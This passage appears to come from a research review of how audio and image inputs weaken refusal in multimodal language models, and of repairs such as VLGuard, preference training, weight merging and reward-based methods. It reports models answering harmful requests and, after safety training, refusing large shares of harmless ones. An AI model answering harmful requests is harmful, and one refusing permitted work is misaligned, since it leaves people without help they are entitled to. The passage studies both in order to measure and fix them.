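| Qwen2.5-Omni, AdvBench | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SafetyBench | 3.4% | 19.3% | 22.4% | 21.9% |

The rate rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and all three falls were in Kimi-Audio. Its drop on AdvBench, from 4.6% to 2.9%, is a difference of nine answers out of 520 and could be chance. The jump to 32.7% with the larger sample is far too big to be chance, but it may still depend on which questions were in the sample, so repeated runs with different samples would be useful.

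Roh and colleagues also ran a version of the control that is missing for images, tuning two of the models on a selected quarter of the questions, once as recordings and once as transcripts. For Audio Flamingo 3, tuning on recordings raised the AdvBench rate from 7.7% to 20.2%, while tuning on transcripts lowered it to 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after tuning on transcripts (16.4%) than on recordings (9.4%). Sound can therefore add to the harm of ordinary tuning, but it doesn't always.

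The models became less likely to refuse without a matching loss of ability. On a spoken reasoning test, badly affected versions of Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 5.3 and 4.0 points lower than the original models, and a badly affected version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored slightly higher than its original. The type of answer in the training data also seems to matter. When two of the models were trained on examples with written-out reasoning, their AdvBench rates rose by less than one point.

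Roh and colleagues conclude that the tuned models still detect harm. To support this, they measured how far each model's internal state lay along a refusal direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, the value at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 or less after tuning on selected recordings. This is evidence that the refusal signal weakened, but they did not directly test whether the models still recognised harmful requests. The measurement for Qwen2.5-Omni is especially fragile because its refusal direction comes from comparing 519 refused requests with the only one the original model answered.

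Tests with a safety prompt give better evidence that the models can still recognize harmful requests. Roh and colleagues told one badly affected version of each model to refuse illegal, harmful or unethical requests. The AdvBench rate fell from 65.6% to 0% in Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to 0% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni. On SafetyBench, the rates fell to between 0.4% and 5.9%. A model can refuse only the harmful requests if it can tell which ones they are. But the reported tests of the prompt included only harmful requests, so the models may have begun to refuse harmless ones too.

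Filtering riskier harmless examples out of the training data was less reliable. In Audio Flamingo 3, the harmful-response rate ended below its original level in all 12 tests. Kimi-Audio had mixed results. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate still rose in 11 of 12 tests, reaching 21.3% in one. The paper's summary that filtering brings the rate close to zero therefore holds only in some cases.

### Recognising harm without refusing

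In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in six audio models that they had not tuned. At each layer, they used a linear probe to separate harmful recordings that had drawn unsafe answers from harmless recordings, and the logit lens to measure the probability of words that begin a refusal. The probes separated the recordings well in the middle and late layers, but the probability of those words stayed near zero.

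The probes may overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmful recordings included several languages and conversations between multiple speakers, while the harmless ones were ordinary synthetic speech, so a probe could partly separate them by sound.

*VoxSafeBench* provides evidence from the models' answers instead of their internal states. Gemini-3-Flash labelled 78.4% of typed English jailbreak prompts as unsafe when asked to judge them, but refused only 17.4% when asked to respond, so recognising harm without refusing is not limited to speech.

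AEGIS, the repair that Liao and colleagues built, uses the harm signal in a middle layer to strengthen refusal in later ones. A small network turns the state in the middle layer into a risk score g between 0 and 1. If g passes a threshold, LoRA weights in the later layers change each state h to

h + α · g · BAh

where A and B are small trained matrices and α sets the strength. The software raises α until the model's output meets a set criterion for refusal, so the method forces a refusal whenever the score is high enough.

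Across six models and three sets of adversarial recordings, AEGIS reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues left the tested set out of training, the share was 2.6%. Over-refusal on a spoken version of XSTest rose by 6.3 points on average. In Gemma 4 E4B it nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%, though Liao and colleagues call the average increase marginal. Applying the same late-layer weights to every request, rather than selectively as AEGIS does, raised Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 for AEGIS.

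The same study tested SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio and found that it raised over-refusal by 41.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement that Lin and colleagues report. The two groups used different harmless requests, and Liao and colleagues set up SARSteer with their own data. SARSteer's balance between safety and usefulness may depend heavily on the examples used to compute the direction.

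Transcribing the recordings with Whisper first did not consistently make the answers safer either. It cut Qwen2-Audio's rate of unsafe answers from 42.5% to 3.2% on the conversations with several speakers, but raised it from 16.7% to 31.1% on another set. If audio input were the only cause of weaker refusal, transcription should have lowered the rate on both sets.

### Refusing harmless speech and missing audible risks

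Audio models also refuse many harmless requests, particularly when the background sound makes clear that an alarming sentence is innocent. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines harmful-sounding speech with sounds from places such as kitchens, sports events and emergency scenes. Human reviewers judged 95.3% of a sample harmless in context. The 12 models tested refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite) of the recordings.

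Judging from the published scores, each of those models refused about 83% of the same sentences when there was no background sound. Adding the scene changed Qwen2-Audio's behaviour far more than the other model's. Qwen2-Audio may have understood the context better, or the noise may have interfered with the speech. Testing with an unrelated background sound would help to tell these explanations apart. Qwen2-Audio had the highest over-refusal rate, 36.8%, of the six models that Liao and colleagues tested on spoken XSTest, so a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

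Average over-refusal fell in every model when Yang, Chun and colleagues added a written description of the background. Instructing GPT-Audio to reason about the whole scene before answering reduced its average from 43.0% to 18.0%. A safety prompt generally increased over-refusal, and some refusal rates reached 100%. Roh and colleagues achieved near-zero harmful-response rates with such a prompt, but it may therefore have made the models much less useful.

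Models can make the opposite mistake when only the sound reveals a risk. In one *VoxSafeBench* task, a child's voice asks for help with something suitable for an adult, such as using a power drill. A good answer would consider the child's age and suggest adult supervision. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time, and Gemini-3-Pro acknowledged the child only 39.5% of the time. When Wang, Liu and colleagues added the sentence "The speaker is a child" to the transcript, text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time, though that figure is generous because it takes the safest result from three models.

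The leading audio models could usually identify such cues when asked about them directly, so failure to detect them doesn't explain most of the gap. Freezing a language model would preserve the caution it learned from text, but the adapter would still have to convey a child's voice in a form that affects the answer the way the written sentence does.

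## Restoring refusal and its cost in usefulness

Training a vision-language model on about 3,000 safety examples is enough to make it refuse harmful requests again, but can also make it refuse harmless ones. Shifting the model's internal states or adding a distance penalty is meant to undo the effect of the image. The methods below instead train the model on safety data or combine the weights of separately trained models.

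### Training on safety examples

Removing harmful examples from LLaVA's training data restored only part of the lost refusal. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced VLGuard, a set of images paired with instructions and safe answers. The training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 harmless ones. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and an answer that explains the problem. Each harmless image comes with two instructions, a harmless one with a normal answer and a harmful one with a refusal. This keeps the model from learning to refuse based on the image alone. GPT-4 with vision wrote the instructions and answers.

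A developer can mix these examples into the visual training or use them for a short extra round afterwards. For the extra round, Zong and colleagues added 5,000 ordinary examples, and full fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5 7B took less than an hour on two A100 processors. The table gives the share of prompts that the model answered without a refusal phrase and its average score on ordinary vision tests.

| Extra training | Harmless text questions answered | Harmful requests about harmless images answered | Harmful images answered | Vision tests |
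|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 41.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text examples from Alpaca | 81.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 61.5 |

The vision scores barely changed, even when the model refused most of the harmless questions, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the over-refusal. The ordinary examples removed most of the over-refusal and worked equally well without images.

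The safety examples needed to include images. When Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety set, LLaVA stopped answering the harmful text requests in AdvBench. But it still answered 85.1% of the harmful requests about harmless images and 87.0% of the requests in FigStep, where the harmful request is written inside the picture. With VLGuard, the FigStep rate fell from 90.4% to zero. This drop is better evidence than the results on VLGuard's own test images, which come from the same collections as its training images.

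### Comparing the repairs

Lee, Kim and colleagues, whose measurements of LLaMA-2 Chat showed the original loss of refusal, also compared several repairs. They used VLGuard both ways, during visual training and after it. They also tried direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training with the loss

−log σ( β · [ log(p(a⁺)/p₀(a⁺)) − log(p(a⁻)/p₀(a⁻)) ] )

Here a⁺ is the better answer, a⁻ is the worse one, p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under a copy from before the training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as training makes the better answer more probable, relative to the worse one, than it is under the copy.

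For this they used two preference datasets: SafeRLHF, which contains only text, and SPA-VL, which includes images. They replaced LLaMA-2 Chat with Tulu-2, which has the same architecture but had received only supervised fine-tuning, because Meta's earlier preference training of LLaMA-2 Chat would have confounded the results.

| Model and repair | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Refusal of harmless questions | Accuracy on image tests |
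|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat with vision, no repair | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| VLGuard mixed into visual training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Tulu-2 with vision, no repair | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| Preference training, text data | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
| Preference training, image data | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

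Mixing VLGuard into the visual training barely reduced usefulness but did little to restore refusal on text-only prompts. All of VLGuard's examples contain images, so the model may have learned to refuse mainly when an image is present. The average rate for images was 3.1%, but it was 39.5% on SIUO, which pairs text and pictures that are harmless separately but dangerous together. SIUO seems to have few prompts, so it hardly affects the average.

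With LLaMA-2 Chat as the language model, using VLGuard afterwards nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless questions, close to the 68.0% LLaMA-2 Chat refused before it had vision. With Vicuna, the same repair raised refusal of harmless questions from 25.3% to 92.8%, far above the original Vicuna's 27.3%. Lee, Kim and colleagues seem to have used VLGuard without the ordinary examples, which would explain why their model refused so much more than Zong and colleagues' repaired LLaVA.

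The fall in image accuracy from 64.3% to 42.3% (given as 42.6% in the paper's text) comes mostly from MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.01. A model that guessed would get about half right, so the repaired model must have stopped giving answers that the scoring program could match, either by refusing or by replying in the wrong format. On the other two tests, it lost 5.2 and 2.8 points. The model therefore lost much less of its vision than the average suggests, although software that needs a yes or no still can't use an answer in the wrong form.

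Preference training with text data reduced harmful answers to text by about a third but did little for images. SPA-VL reduced harmful answers to both, but it also tripled refusal of harmless questions and lowered the MME score from 63.2 to 50.2. Its 19.5% for text is probably too low, since weighting its two test scores as in the other rows would give about 23%. Preference training took about 18 hours on four H100 processors, compared with about one hour for the extra round of VLGuard.

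### Merging two sets of weights

Lee, Kim and colleagues got their best balance by averaging two models. One was the model they had trained on VLGuard after its visual training. The other came from the same vision-language model, but they had trained it further on conversations about images. Each weight of the merged model is

θ_merged = α · θ_safe + (1 − α) · θ_chat

with α = 0.4. Both models started from the same weights θ₀, so the formula is equivalent to

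θ_merged = θ₀ + 0.4 · Δ_safe + 0.6 · Δ_chat

where each Δ is the change that one round of training made. The merged model keeps 40% of the safety training's change and 60% of the chat training's.

Its harmful-response rate was 0.31% on text and 0.72% on images, as low as the safety-trained model's. Its accuracy on image tests was 61.6%, up from 42.3%. Most of this recovery must come from MME, because the safety-trained model had lost only a few points on the other two tests. Evidently, less safety training was enough to restore refusal and did less damage to the format of the answers.

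To choose α, the researchers averaged the accuracy on image tests with 100% minus the mean harmful-response rate. The merged model scored 80.5, and the same calculation gives about 70 for both ways of using VLGuard. However, the measure ignores over-refusal, and the researchers chose α on the same tests they report. They report how often the merged model refused harmless questions only for the Vicuna version, which refused 31.1% of them. That is much better than 92.8%, but the merged Vicuna's image accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 61.1% without any repair. With the other language model, merging barely reduced image accuracy.

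Two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE, scored slightly lower than the plain average. Merging needs no further training, but it requires two trained models with the same architecture. Lee, Kim and colleagues warn that it may work less well if the two models were trained too differently.

They argue that safety training and visual training change a model in different directions, so doing both at once gives a poor compromise. As evidence, they gave harmful questions to a chat-trained model and a safety-trained model, and compared the internal states of each with those of the model both started from. The chat-trained model's states stayed similar throughout, while the safety-trained model's similarity fell to nearly 0.7 in the upper layers.

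This shows that safety training had the larger effect on harmful questions, as intended, but not that the two kinds of training change the weights in opposite directions. If they did, averaging should have cancelled part of each change, yet the merged LLaMA-2 model kept nearly all of its refusal and most of its accuracy. The angle between Δ_safe and Δ_chat would show more directly whether the changes are opposed.

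### Over-refusal in newer models

Training on VLGuard harms some recent models far more. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that may look alarming, the model's refusal rate rose from 21.0% to 95.0%, and the 4-billion-weight version's rose from 27.0% to 98.3%. The larger model's average on five tests of general ability fell from 78.0 to 16.9, and its score on multiple-choice science questions fell from 91.9 to 5.6, well below chance.

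Rong and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting and to the model no longer following the answer format the tests require. They trained all the language model's weights for three passes through the data, and they don't mention using the ordinary examples that protected LLaVA. The benefit was also small, because the original model already scored 89 out of 100 for safety against jailbreaks and training raised that only to 97.

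Their own method, SafeGRPO, uses reinforcement learning that penalises both kinds of mistake. The model must first label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, then answer or refuse. The reward is

R = F · (0.5 · R_tag + 0.5 · R_behaviour)

F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. R_tag is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If it is right, R_tag is 0.5, plus 0.25 each for correct labels on the image and the text. R_behaviour is 1 only if the model labels the combination correctly and either refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. A model that refuses everything therefore loses half or all of the reward on every safe request.

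Rong and colleagues trained on about 3,000 image-text pairs with labels from GPT-5. The 8-billion-weight model's safety score rose to 99, its refusal of harmless requests fell slightly to 20.0%, and its general score rose slightly to 78.8. Safety training therefore doesn't have to make a model refuse more harmless requests, at least if the model starts out fairly safe.

### Captions as a route to text refusal

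In *SafeCap*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to use the refusal that a language model learned from text. They train a vision-language model to write a caption before its answer, so that a danger visible in the picture also appears in words.

A judging model gives each answer a usefulness score u and a risk score h, both from 0 to 5. The reward for the answer is

R_answer = u · γʰ, with γ = 0.35

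An answer with a usefulness of 4 earns 4 points if it carries no risk and about 0.5 if its risk score is 2. An empty refusal also earns little, because its usefulness is low. For the caption, a frozen text-only model answers the same question from the caption alone, and

R_caption = g · u_caption

where u_caption measures how much the caption describes. The factor g is 1 if the two answers agree about whether the situation is safe, and 0 if they don't. A detailed caption that leaves out the weapon on the table should therefore earn nothing if it leads the text model to miss the danger.

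Safety scores for the caption-first method rose by 3.7 to 19.0 points in four versions of Qwen3.5. Those gains look smaller compared with the scores of untrained models that answered without a caption.

| Qwen3.5 model | No caption, untrained | Caption first, untrained | Caption first, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, instruction-tuned | 51.2 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 57.0 | 50.4 | 57.1 |
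| 2 billion, base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 45.4 |
| 4 billion, base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 59.4 |

Asking the instruction-tuned models for a caption made their answers less safe, and the training recovered some or all of that loss. The smaller instruction-tuned model would have been safer with no caption and no training. SafeCap clearly improved only the base models, which had not gone through the usual instruction tuning. In the larger base model, supervised training and preference training on the same SPA-VL data reached only 43.2 and 41.4, so the rewards made a large difference there. The average vision score stayed at about 53.

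### Refusing in words but not in coordinates

Some vision-language models can answer with a point or a box on the image, which a robot or a program that clicks on a screen can act on. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when the answer is a location. They wrote 15,401 harmful requests in two forms, one asking for text and the other for a location. One request is for the part of a room where someone could inject drugs without staff noticing.

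Five models refused far less often when a request asked for a location than when it asked for a text answer. On requests for direct harm, they refused an average of 62.9% of the time for text and 19.4% for locations. The gap ranged from 31 to 59 percentage points across three kinds of harm, and safety instructions in the system prompt did not close it.

Shayegani and colleagues repaired each model with a small dataset of 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests and 1,548 ordinary location tasks. For the harmless requests, they used the model's own answers from before the repair, after removing refusals and answers with wrong locations. They then varied the form of the safety data for Qwen3-VL-8B.

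| Safety data | Direct harm refused, location | Direct harm refused, text | Harmless requests refused, MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| Both forms | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |
| Text answers only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |

Safety examples with text answers did not improve refusal when the model was asked for locations. Safety examples with location answers improved refusal in both forms, but the model became far too cautious in text unless the training data also included harmless text examples. Ordinary location tasks also mattered for the model's accuracy at finding objects, which hardly changed with both forms of safety data (65.5% before and 65.4% after) but fell to 6.7% when the researchers removed every example that contained coordinates.

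### Safety training without safety labels

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, report a repair whose training data contains no refusals. Because training on narrow harmful material can make a model broadly harmful, they reasoned that training on threatening pictures might make it broadly more cautious. They had GPT-4o-mini turn abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of menacing scenes, and an image generator made 700 pictures from the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini also answered neutral questions about the scenes, such as which elements are present. They then tuned each vision-language model with LoRA on the resulting 4,200 examples, which took three to six hours on one processor.

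In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average harmful-response rate on three tests fell from 38.8% to 14.2%, about the same as with VLGuard (14.4%). The repaired model refused 2.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 9.0% after VLGuard. VLGuard did better on FigStep.

This result is surprising, because tuning on harmless material often weakens refusal. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the threatening images. The effect became weaker when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with stronger models, which they attribute to less consistent images. But the replacement models also wrote the answers, so the wording of GPT-4o-mini's answers could have made the difference. Training on ordinary scenes with the same questions and the same answering model would help settle this.

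### Who has to make the repair

The developer of a released text model can't apply any of these repairs to an adapter that someone else builds later. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse written requests, but Baseten chose the pictures and answers used to train the projector. Whoever builds the adapter decides whether its training includes safety examples. Zong and colleagues urge builders to include them, and VLGuard's 3,000 examples would add only about 2% to the conversations Baseten used. So far, the builders of the GLM-5.2, Laguna, DeepSeek and gpt-oss adapters have published no refusal tests with images.

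Nearly all of these repairs tune the language model, which can change its behaviour on text. Builders can avoid this by using LoRA and switching off the LoRA weights in text-only conversations. LLaVA-1.5 7B learned to refuse VLGuard's harmful requests about as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

The repair can also go in the adapter. In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024) added a second projector to LLaVA to capture signs of risk, along with trainable safety tokens and a classifier that identifies the type and level of danger. They first trained these parts with the rest of the model frozen. When the system runs, it can use the classifier's result to add a written warning to the prompt, which a frozen language model could also use. But they then tuned the language model too, and the main results, such as a rise in the safety score from 6.39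 to 8.18 out of 10, include the effect of that tuning.

A builder could also add refusals and ordinary answers to the projector's training data. Since GLM-5.2's projector learned to suppress reasoning, a projector can probably learn to encourage refusal too. Meta used safety examples for its Llama 3 image adapter, but that adapter is about 2,000 times the size of GLM-5.2's projector. The smaller projector may not separate harmful from harmless requests as well.

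Any such repair needs to be tested for over-refusal with images as well as text. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B refused only 1.1% of safe requests given as plain text, but up to 54.5% when the same words appeared in an image. XSTest would have missed this difference because it contains only text.
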